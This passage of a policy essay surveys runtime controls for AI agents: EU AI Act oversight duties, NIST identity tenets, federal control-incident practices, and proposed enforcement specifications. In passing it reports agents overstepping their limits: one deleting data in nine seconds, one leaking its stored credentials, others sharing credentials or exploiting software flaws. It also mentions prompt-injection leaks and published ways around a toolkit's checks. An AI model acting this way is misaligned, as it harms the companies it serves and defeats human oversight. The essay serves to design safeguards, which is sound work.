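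Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

It is unclear whether an ordinary permission prompt would count as effective oversight. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that a company's reviewers catch errors. The company might answer that Article 14 is about what the design enables people to do, and that a clear prompt makes oversight possible even if a reviewer ignores it. But Article 14 also mentions automation bias, which weakens that answer because the drafters evidently expected people to trust the system too much.

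An unattended agent could probably comply with Article 14 if somebody receives alerts and can stop it in time. But a stop button would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. A provider could address such cases with a built-in check that holds or refuses irreversible actions. Article 14 allows this check but does not specifically require it.

### Which agents the Act covers

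The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. Article 14 applies to an agent only if its use is high-risk. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include recruitment, credit scoring, parts of education and law enforcement, and the safety of critical infrastructure. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, also counts as high-risk.

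Article 14 probably does not cover the quarterly report agent, because preparing a company's own financial report is not on the list. The agent could still leak market-sensitive figures, and other laws, such as those on market abuse and data protection, might apply to such a leak.

If the company used the same agent to rank job applicants, that use would be high-risk. The company might also become the provider, because Article 25 gives the provider's duties to a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A company that connects an off-the-shelf agent to its recruitment database could therefore become responsible for designing the oversight, even though somebody else wrote the harness.

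These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the EU passed in 2026, postponed their starting date, which many papers still give as August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

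European standards should eventually provide more detail. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on human oversight, logging and the other high-risk requirements. The bodies missed the original 2025 deadline, and the Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the requirements in November 2025. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a listed standard for human oversight, each company has to make its own case that its oversight is effective.

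### The US standards programme

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. In February, the centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work, so it doesn't impose duties or prescribe a mechanism.

Many of the companies that responded wanted NIST to start with identity. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others want agents to have their own verifiable credentials, limited permissions, and access that can be ended at machine speed. It describes a consensus that SP 800-63, NIST's guidelines on digital identity, is the foundation but incomplete for agents.

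Okta sells identity software, so its preference is unsurprising. But the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, also told NIST that its members see a gap between the fine-grained answers that users and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have deployed.

The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project would cover how to identify an agent, grant it rights, link it to the person it acts for and log what it does. It would also track where an agent's data came from, which is needed to enforce the rule against emailing restricted records.

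The paper's questions to the public are more revealing than its list of standards. Booth and colleagues asked how a company can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, how an agent might convey the intent of an action, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. The quarterly report raises all three problems.

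NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said that more respondents favoured adapting existing standards than writing new ones. NIST originally planned to cover only agents inside companies but has since added consumer uses.

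### Federal practices for control incidents

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). NSA is the signals intelligence agency and CISA the civilian cybersecurity agency. A September executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the term does not imply any particular level of capability.

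The ten practices are voluntary and cover five stages: preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to deployers.

An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that undermine the policies, controls or security measures, written or implied, that its operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. The incident does not have to involve hacking or affect an outsider, and an unauthorised payment could qualify. The agencies call an event a near-miss if nothing went wrong but an incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk.

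"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take. If the report agent emails unpublished revenue figures to an outsider because it misjudged what the task allowed, and the leak is significant, that is a control incident. If it sends the same email because of text planted on a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed and the prompt injection as a different kind of problem. The company loses the same information either way, and it may not know at first which kind of incident it has.

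The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* bases the distinction on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. That is useful to a laboratory studying what its models do unprompted, but a company that deploys agents needs a plan for both cases.

The first practice covers technical controls. Among other things, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations:

- give each agent only the access its task needs
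- state the limits of the task clearly in the agent's instructions
- restrict network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, and route it through a monitored gateway
- write a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and build the infrastructure to enforce it automatically
- build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly
- expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently

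A gateway can block traffic to any destination that is not on the approved list. The wording allows the automated control policy to be either a policy engine that refuses an action before it takes effect or software that shuts the agent down after an alarm. The practices do not specify a format for the rules or a maximum error rate for the checks.

Parnes, the security vendor's executive, objects that the practices neglect the victims. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half of the incidents affected an outside party. None of the affected organisations he lists was training or testing an agent at the time. His criticism is fair about the practices' main audience, but one of the ten practices does cover coordinating with affected parties.

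His other, more technical objection is that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but not the identity layer, which is the accounts and tokens an agent uses to reach other systems. Logs kept by those systems are useful evidence because the agent did not write them. If a company rents its agents from a vendor, those logs may also be the only detailed records the company controls.

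ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes NIST's report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The report found that ordinary network, device and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions. Participants also warned that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that still has access to other services. They wanted companies to be able to revoke the agent's credentials and contain it based on its permissions.

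### The ten design tenets

NIST's identity project produced its most specific guidance on 27 October 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The ten tenets describe what an identity system for agents should achieve in both companies and consumer services. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes their combined content as follows:

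- Each agent is an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for.
- The organisation can trace each agent back to whoever launched it.
- An agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What an agent has permission to do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- The system makes access decisions deterministically, so the same request under the same conditions gets the same answer.
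- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, captures its actions.

In 1972, Anderson's panel wanted a monitor that no program could tamper with, and the tenets call for much the same protection for an agent's records. The tenet requiring deterministic decisions also limits the role of a model reviewer. The reviewer could add a second opinion about an action, but a system that granted access on the reviewer's judgement alone would not satisfy this tenet.

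NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The evidence supports this if "guardrails" means instructions and checks by a model, since Claude Code's reviewer missed 17% of the real overreach cases in Anthropic's first test. NIST wants companies to have limits that still hold when the model makes a mistake, but it is not telling them to remove those checks.

Biometric Update gives the example of a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate access on their behalf. Preventing this requires several of the tenets together. The system has to record who delegated the task, limit the agent's access, keep the policy out of the agent's control and decide each request by fixed rules.

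The tenets are design goals and do not prescribe a product or protocol. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans to test implementations in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with example designs. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence invites comments on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, so companies can still influence the result. Until the guide appears, a company can use the tenets as a checklist, but it has no official test to pass.

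### Other guidance and certification

Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published a guide for organisations adopting agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, on 1 May 2026. The National Law Review is wrong to call the October practices the first government effort of this kind. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes the guide's advice to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". The guide also warns that an agent with too much access can leave logs that look legitimate, because it acts under a trusted identity.

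In a survey by the vendor Kiteworks, 60% of organisations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent and 63% could not enforce limits on an agent's purpose. Zuplo, which sells software for controlling access to online services, cites these figures, and both vendors gain from such findings. If the first figure is roughly right, many organisations would struggle to provide the stop button that Article 14 requires for high-risk uses.

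SR 26-2, the April 2026 guidance for US banks, reportedly does not cover generative or agentic AI. If so, a bank using agents would still have to meet its other legal duties, but it would have to look elsewhere for advice on how to control those agents.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary and addresses deployers directly. It asks organisations to assess and limit risks beforehand, for example by restricting an agent's tools and autonomy. It also asks them to keep people meaningfully accountable, which includes deciding where an agent needs human approval, to apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and to give users the information and training they need. A company could follow the framework with permission prompts, a policy engine or both.

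ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) applies it to agents, recommending that companies register each agent, review its access regularly, retire it when nobody needs it, and make every meaningful action traceable to a specific identity. An auditor can certify a company's management system under the standard, but that doesn't show that any particular check would block a dangerous email.

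AIUC-1 is a certification standard that is more directly about agents and covers areas such as security, safety and reliability. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a private firm that also works on insurance for agents, created it. Certification combines an audit with technical testing of the agent, so AIUC-1 comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to a shared level of assurance. A certificate would be most useful to a buyer comparing two runtime checks if it came with error rates and the test cases behind them.

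| Text | Who must follow it | Result it seeks | Mechanism it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Effective oversight by people | Stop button or similar; other measures left open |
| Federal incident practices | Nobody; mainly for organisations training or testing agents | Prevention of and response to control incidents | Approved network destinations, monitored gateway, automated control policy |
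| NIST design tenets | Nobody; for organisations building identity systems | Accountable agents with limited access | Deterministic access decisions and tamper-evident records, with no set product |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody; for organisations deploying agents | Limited risk and accountable people | Approval checkpoints and technical controls, with the design left open |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose certification | A managed process for AI | None specific to agents' actions |
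| AIUC-1 | Companies that choose certification | Tested and audited agents | Audit and technical tests |

### The case for starting with identity

Much of this guidance assumes that governance should start with an agent's identity. The best argument for this is that companies already have most of the tools. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* explained that many security problems with agents are decades old. People share passwords with agents, leave long-lived access keys in files, and grant far more access than the task needs. Existing standards provide short-lived tokens for specific services and ways to tie a token to the program that requested it, so a stolen copy won't work.

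PocketOS illustrates the point. If the token that its agent found had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by then.

A company can go further and keep credentials away from the agent entirely. Vinay Thakker, a technology executive interviewed in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), recommends a proxy that works like this:

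1. The report agent requests revenue data, without holding a password for the finance database.
2. The proxy verifies the agent's identity.
3. It obtains a short-lived credential that covers only this request, attaches it and forwards the request.
4. The database returns the data, and the agent never sees the credential.

Okta's tests suggest why limiting an agent's access to credentials matters. Researchers asked an agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it typed its entire store of passwords and keys into a visible field although nobody had asked for them, according to SC Media's *Phishing the agent*. Okta sells the remedy, but an agent without access to passwords can't leak them, regardless of whose product is used.

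Thakker would also give every agent its own identity. If an agent works for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both have permission to do. An agent working for a finance analyst could then read a table only if the analyst could read it too, and the log would show both names. If the agent used the analyst's login instead, the log would show only the analyst, and nobody could tell whether the analyst or the agent had sent an email.

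Identity controls also avoid part of the portability problem. A rule written for Claude Code's hooks must be changed to run in Codex, but a database that checks tokens can apply the same limits to both. The limits also hold in unattended runs, and a company can revoke an agent's access without the agent's cooperation. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues that US agencies' existing security programmes provide much of the necessary framework. "Zero trust" means verifying each request instead of trusting everything inside the organisation's network.

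Clear limits on access would also reduce the number of requests a person has to approve. NIST warns that an agent that keeps asking for access trains people to click "allow" automatically, much as attackers wear down users with repeated login requests until they approve one.

### Who may act, and whether this action fits the task

The quarterly report example shows the argument's limit, because every identity check passes even when the agent emails the unpublished figures to the wrong person. The agent has its own identity, the analyst has delegated the task, both tokens are valid, and the agent has permission to read the revenue table and send email.

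Thakker accepts that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy "stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has". A proxy that attaches a credential to every request can make things worse, because it will help the agent carry out an attacker's instructions. He therefore wants the proxy to have its own limits, including a list of approved destinations.

More detailed permissions can narrow the gap. For example, the company could let the agent email only the auditor, only for this report, and only for one hour. That would stop the agent from emailing strangers, but it would not have prevented the leak in Hossain and colleagues' invoice scenario, because the agent and the auditor were both authorised and only the contents of the file were wrong.

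Detailed permissions also require someone to know beforehand what the agent will need. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops or asks for more access, and the approval prompts return. If they are broad enough to cover every way the agent might do the task, they also allow some actions the user never wanted. Booth and colleagues raised this problem in their concept paper, and the tenets do not remove it.

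Several readers who commented on NIST's August post made the same objection. One wrote that "permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another wrote that an agent can change tools, delegate to another agent or find a new route after it receives authorisation, so that each step is valid but the overall sequence no longer matches what the user approved. Some commenters were promoting their own products, but Kaptein and colleagues' formal model supports the argument, since access control decisions do not depend on what the agent read earlier.

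Identity controls would also have helped more in some of the laboratory incidents than in others. They might have helped at Hugging Face where, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another. They would have done little for the Medicare portal, where the agent exploited a software flaw, or in Google's exercise, where the test environment was online.

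Existing identity systems may need more adaptation than the strongest version of the argument suggests. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, first tried to extend its risk framework for people to cover agents, then decided that agents needed a separate one. An agent may exist for only seconds, and it can have thousands of copies. It can also gain new capabilities while its permissions stay the same, which Kantara calls "identity drift". A company that approved the report agent when it could only draw charts should review its access before adding a tool that runs code.

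Identity is still a useful starting point, because a policy engine can't apply the right rule without identifying the agent and whoever it is acting for. NIST's August post mentions AuthZEN, a specification for sending access queries to an external policy engine in a common format. The mail server could use it to check whether this agent may send this email to this recipient. To refuse the email with the revenue figures, the engine would still need a record of what the agent had read earlier.

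## What a standard mechanism would need to provide

In 2026, several companies and standards groups proposed mechanisms that would do more than identify an agent and limit its access. Hardly anyone has used these proposals in live systems, so they are weak evidence of what works. They are more useful for learning what designers think is missing, although many of those designers have a commercial interest because they sell products meant to provide it.

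When Microsoft introduced its Agent Control Specification in June, it said security teams had no standard way to set, enforce and audit rules across agents. Its customers had each been building their own checks. The proposals and the failures in the incident reports together point to seven functions that a standard mechanism would need to provide.

### Who is acting, and for whom

An agent needs its own identity. A community group calls this its most important recommendation in the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). Its members reported that private equity firms had AI assistants log in to email as the firms' partners while researching acquisitions, and that insurers had agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the logs named only the person. The group gives no figures for how common this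 is.

The agent also shouldn't be able to choose its own identity. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe, the platform checks which program is running and where, then issues a credential that expires within minutes. If the harness instead accepted a name written in the request, an agent that could edit the request could impersonate another.

The mechanism must also trace the agent's authority back to a person and let the company withdraw it. A request may pass from a person to an assistant, then to a specialist agent, then to an outside service, which can identify only the last agent in the chain. The OpenID Foundation group wants each agent to pass on the name of the original person, and never more authority than it received. The company should be able to cut off one agent without disabling the person's account. Long-lived credentials make this harder, and the group's members had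 found agents using tokens valid for four months.

The group says no existing framework settles whose permissions apply when a shared agent serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. The company could limit the agent to actions that all twelve are allowed to take, but adding one member with few permissions would then restrict the agent for everyone.

### Deciding before the action takes effect

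Only a decision made before the agent acts can prevent a loss as fast as the one at PocketOS. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the agent sends each proposed action to a separate service, which refuses any type of action that nobody has defined. The service reports the refusal to the operator, who can decide whether to write a rule for that action. It keeps one entry for each type of action, because a refused agent may retry hundreds of times and would otherwise fill the log. It stores the names of the action's fields but not their contents, because nobody has yet classified the contents as safe to keep.

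Such a service only covers agents that use it. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore treat finding unregistered agents as a separate problem, along with detecting changes to an agent's components. Editing a tool's description, for example, could change the agent's behaviour without any change to its code. A company needs to do both, but neither is part of deciding on a single action.

Rules must also be able to refer to an agent's earlier steps, as in the path policies of Kaptein and colleagues. In Microsoft's example, a token for the chat service Slack is harmless while an agent posts meeting notes but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

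A mechanism that can require human approval also needs to define what happens when no one answers. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lets a policy allow an action, allow it with a warning, refuse it, change it or escalate it. The harness must refuse an escalated action if no approval service is available. The documentation doesn't mention a time limit for replying once a person has received the request.

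Refusal is a sensible default for an email, but an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database may do more harm by stopping than by finishing. Whoever writes a rule should therefore be able to set the time limit and the default for each kind of action.

### Stopping the agent and keeping a record

An operator must be able to stop a running agent. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the service checks a kill switch before every decision, so the switch takes effect at the agent's next request, even if the agent's credential is still valid. The switch can't end a script that is already running, so the harness or operating system has to terminate that process.

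The last function is to keep a record that the agent cannot alter. Without one, a company may not be able to tell which tool call caused a loss, a threat that Jin and colleagues call repudiation. Oswal and Cadeddu's system signs each entry and includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, that links it to the entries before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. Customers can export the record and verify it with an independent tool.

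This protects the record from the agent better than from the operator. An operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the whole history and re-sign it, and only someone with an earlier copy could prove it. If the service signs each entry before it answers, agents have to queue, but if it signs a moment later, someone could briefly alter the entry unnoticed.

The record should also include which rules were in force. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the company's Agent Governance Toolkit allows every action if a developer forgets to load rules, and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed".

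### One email, step by step

Suppose that at 6:40 on a Friday evening, the report agent tries to email the finished report to the company's outside auditor. It read the unpublished revenue at 4:02, and the company forbids external email after such a read unless the finance director approves. None of the proposals specifies this whole exchange, so the format below is only an illustration loosely based on their fields.

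```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY: not a published format

Request, from the harness to the policy engine
{
  "request_id": "r-4471",
  "agent": "report-agent, run 88",
  "acting_for": "analyst-12",
  "authority_ends": "21:00",
  "action": "send_email",
  "recipient": "auditor, external",
  "content_hash": "9f2c...",
  "earlier_reads": ["finance.revenue, restricted, 16:02"]
}

Decision, from the policy engine to the harness
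{
  "request_id": "r-4471",
  "decision": "escalate",
  "rule": "restricted-email, version 7",
  "approver": "finance-director",
  "answer_by": "19:10",
  "if_no_answer": "refuse"
}
```

1. The agent requests the email. The harness holds it and sends the request to the policy engine. The harness fills in the identity and the earlier reads itself, because an agent misled by planted text might leave out the revenue table.
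2. The engine verifies the agent's credential, confirms that the analyst's authority covers this task and has not expired, and checks that nobody has switched the agent off.
3. The engine applies the rule. The recipient is external and the agent has read restricted records, so the engine escalates the request.
4. The finance director receives the report, the recipient's address and the list of earlier reads, and has 30 minutes to answer. The request goes to the director's verified account, so an impostor with the same display name can't approve it.
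5. Nobody answers by 7:10, so the engine refuses. The harness drops the email, saves the report as a draft for Monday and ends the run.
6. The engine writes a signed entry containing the request, the version of the rule, the approver, the time limit and the refusal.

If the director had approved at 7:05, the engine would have repeated step 2, because somebody might have revoked the agent's access in the meantime. It would also have compared the fingerprint of the email and its attachment with the one in the request, so that the agent couldn't replace the report after approval. A credential that lasts only minutes would probably have expired while the director was reading, so the harness would have needed a new one.

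The exchange gets the right facts to the right person, but the director may still approve without reading them.

### What each proposal covers

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for proving how an agent ran. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE. The specification came from OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, a way to protect data in memory even from the machine's operator. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it.

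The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) lists the agent, the model and the sensitivity of the data. It also contains fingerprints of the rules and of the tool-call transcript, and shows whether the software was enforcing the rules. The processor provides evidence of the environment the agent ran in, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the operator's account. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OPAQUE cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for such records. The company argues that written policies and sandbox settings can't by themselves prove which controls stayed in force.

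A separate program, TRACE's reference runtime, enforces rules on tool calls, while TRACE itself doesn't decide whether an action may go ahead. A valid record doesn't show that the rules were good, since a rule that allowed everything would have a fingerprint too. To judge the rules, an auditor would have to obtain and read them.

*Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026) describes Microsoft software that developers can install to get agent identities, approval workflows, a kill switch and a policy engine that intercepts each action. The toolkit connects to the hooks that agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI already provide. Microsoft says the engine evaluates rules in under a tenth of a millisecond, but lists as a limitation that exchanges between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds. Both delays are much shorter than a model's response time.

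In May, Microsoft acknowledged in that list that the toolkit could not connect separate permitted actions, such as reading a customer database and posting to Slack. The June specification, which Microsoft is making the toolkit's policy layer, partly solves this by letting the harness send the engine a snapshot of the session that includes earlier tool calls. But Microsoft's engine keeps no history, so the harness has to record it. Two companies could load the same rule and get different decisions because one harness failed to log a read.

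The toolkit is also stricter in some parts than in others. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination*, which covers communication between agents, requires unknown agents to complete a handshake before taking part and requires every check to refuse access if it fails. But a policy engine with no rules loaded lets everything through, because having no rules doesn't count as a failure.

Oswal and Cadeddu propose "Five Primitives": discovery, identity, governance, attestation (a verifiable record) and supply chain. They argue that an agent needs all five, but do not claim that the five are enough. The system they describe is their own company's, and its discovery and supply chain parts are only partly built.

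The other candidates are narrower. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, so a draft does not have the IETF's endorsement. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for an agent's messages and tool calls that different vendors could share. *AGTP-LOG* (IETF, 2026) is a draft for recording when a platform creates, changes or revokes an agent's identity. The platform signs the entries, so the agent can't forge them. *AGTP-TRUST* (IETF, 2026), one company's submission, covers how to verify an agent's identity and score its trustworthiness.

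The OpenID Foundation already has specifications for establishing which organisations' credentials to trust and for sharing security events. For longer chains of delegation, a group at the foundation points to transaction tokens, which an IETF working group is still developing and are not yet widely used.

A dash in the table means that the published descriptions don't include the function.

| | TRACE | Microsoft's toolkit | Five Primitives | IETF and OpenID work |
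|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Specification | Software that includes a specification | Design paper about a vendor's product | Drafts, standards and recommendations |
| Agent identity | Names the agent in the record | Yes | Yes, with short-lived credentials | Yes |
| Traceable, revocable authority | – | Revocation | Revocation | Both recommended; delegation tokens in development |
| Decision before the action | In a separate runtime | Yes | Yes | Recommended, at a gateway |
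| Rules about earlier steps | – | If the harness supplies them | – | – |
| Response when nobody answers | – | Refuses if no approval service is available | – | – |
| Way to stop the agent | – | Kill switch | Kill switch, checked at every request | Revocation of credentials |
| Record the agent can't alter | Signed, with evidence from the processor | Log of attempts, not outcomes | Signed and linked entries | Draft formats |
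| Documented use | Nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks | Private preview of the specification | A few private pilots | None given for the drafts |

The evidence of adoption is weak. Automated systems can download the same package repeatedly, so 135,000 downloads could represent far fewer organisations. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, found no cited production deployments of Microsoft's software. IBM and KPMG, which took part in the specification's private preview, praise it on Microsoft's site, but partner endorsements don't cover failures.

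The candidates are also less independent than they look. Microsoft names Imran Siddique as the creator of its toolkit, and the Linux Foundation quotes an Imran Siddique as OPAQUE's chief platform officer. They are probably the same person, in which case the agreement between the toolkit and TRACE partly reflects one designer's views.

### Deciding what to check at runtime

A company that had all seven functions would still have to decide which of its requirements to enforce with them. Koch proposed a method for this in April 2026. It starts with a requirement from a standard or company policy, rewrites it as a precise control, and assigns it to the stage where the company can best apply it. Koch's example is an office purchasing agent, but a hospital can use the method just as well.

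Suppose a hospital uses an agent to write discharge letters and send them to patients' family doctors. One requirement is that letters must reach the right doctor. Koch's method breaks this down into seven parts:

- **Who acts:** the letter agent
- **Action:** sending a letter
- **What it affects:** the patient's medical information
- **Condition:** the address belongs to the doctor registered for that patient
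- **Decision:** allow or refuse
- **Evidence:** a signed entry with the address and the result of the check
- **Owner:** the head of medical records

The hospital then considers six questions. Must it prevent the harm beforehand? Can software observe the relevant facts in time? Is the rule exact? How much human judgement does it need? Can anyone undo a mistake? Would the evidence clearly establish what happened? For four possible requirements, the answers might be:

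| Requirement | Main considerations | Where to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Letters go only to the patient's registered doctor | The rule is exact, and nobody can recall a letter once the doctor has read it | Runtime check |
| The agent reads only the records of patients on its ward | The hospital can limit access before the agent starts | Design time, with a runtime check when patients move |
| The letter recommends the right treatment | A mistake could be serious, but spotting it takes clinical judgement | A clinician's approval before sending |
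| Letters are equally clear for patients from different backgrounds | A pattern appears only across many letters | Regular audit |

Treatment is the hard case because the possible harm favours a check before sending, but software can't reliably make the judgement. Koch sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person by default. The hospital could also split the requirement. Software could check that the dose in the letter matches the prescription on file, which is an exact comparison, and the clinician would then only have to judge whether the prescription was right.

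The address check is also simpler if the hospital gives the agent a tool that sends letters but no general email or web access.

Koch has not tested the method on real deployments. The six questions have no weights, so two hospitals could answer them identically and still choose differently. The method is most useful for making someone write down the condition, the evidence and the owner, because a vague requirement is hard to state in that form.

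### The dispute over standardising

The most practical argument for a standard is that it would make rules portable. A company with 20 rules and four agent products may have to maintain 80 versions. With a shared format, it would maintain 20 rules and four connections, one for each product. Microsoft demonstrated this with a rule that an agent must not email outside recipients. A Python program and a Node program loaded the same rule file, and both blocked a prohibited email.

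However, both programs run the same Microsoft engine, so this is evidence of portability between programming languages, not between vendors. Even that portability was incomplete. In May, the toolkit's Python and .NET versions began agent identifiers with `did:mesh`, while three other versions used `did:agentmesh`, so a rule that matched one prefix would miss agents with the other. Microsoft planned to fix this, but a standard would have to settle such details.

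A standard could also make audits comparable. If every product used the same format for requests, rules and decisions, an auditor could follow a task from one vendor's agent to another's without translating two sets of logs. A shared record format would help even if each company kept its own rule language.

The third benefit would be shared testing. Microsoft's conformance tests run the same inputs through several versions of its software and check whether the verdicts match, but not whether they are correct. A shared set of dangerous and harmless actions could also be used to measure error rates, which vendors now calculate on different cases. None of the candidates includes such a set.

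But a format fixed too early could preserve its designers' mistakes. Microsoft's toolkit merged 45 Python packages into 5 within months of its release, according to Rubinlake. The control specification was still a beta in June, and its list of possible verdicts changed when Microsoft moved it into the toolkit. TRACE's developers also warn of possible breaking changes before version 1.0. A company that wrote any of these early versions into a long contract could soon regret it. This is a good reason to start with a small standard that covers the request, the decision and the record, and to leave the rule language open. Microsoft's specification already accepts rules in more than one language.

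Companies could also comply with a standard without becoming safer. Koch notes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful runtime controls. A technical standard reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a conforming engine can run bad rules or none. Rubinlake cites outside testers who published 15 ways around the toolkit's checks, even though they considered its architecture sound on paper. Certifying only the format would not reveal such flaws.

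Sectors also have different needs. A hospital's rules depend on its patients and their doctors, while a delivery company's robots need protection against collisions. Microsoft gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets approval to move to a spot where a person is standing. Microsoft's toolkit has no information about the robot's surroundings, and the company considers physical agents out of scope. A common standard could define the request and let each sector add its own fields, but those additions would make rules less portable.

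Finally, large vendors might shape a standard to suit their products. TRACE's records depend on particular processor features, and AMD and Intel, which both sell processors with those features, helped write TRACE. Smaller companies may also find compliance more expensive. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a governed agent needs several times the code of an equivalent ungoverned agent. Most of that code is reusable, so the cost per agent is much lower for a company with dozens of agents than for a company with one.

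Neutral governance reduces this risk, and the Linux Foundation now provides it for TRACE. Microsoft said in April that it also wanted to move its toolkit to a foundation, but it had not done so when Rubinlake wrote its review. Large vendors would also keep their advantage if things stayed as they are. The OpenID Foundation group says competition gives companies little reason to make their products work together and encourages them to keep customers inside their own systems.

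The arguments for a shared request and record therefore seem stronger than those for a complete standard mechanism. Some companies need neither. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that checks inside the agent are simpler, faster and good enough if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with no outside parties, and no one has to prove to others what it did.

At the other extreme, some researchers think certain agents should not run unattended, however good the mechanism is. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They are most concerned about agents that can write and run their own code without limits set in advance, and they prefer designs that leave people with meaningful control. The error rates of automated checks give this view some support, because a check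 that misses even a few per cent of dangerous actions is a poor safeguard where one mistake could kill somebody.

The argument is weaker for an agent that writes code overnight in a sandbox with no network access and no valuable data, because it can do little damage there. The risk depends on both what the agent can reach and how freely it can act. A runtime mechanism could enforce a narrower limit by refusing certain actions unless a named person has recently confirmed that they are on duty. The hospital's agent could then draft letters all night but could not change a prescription when no clinician was available.
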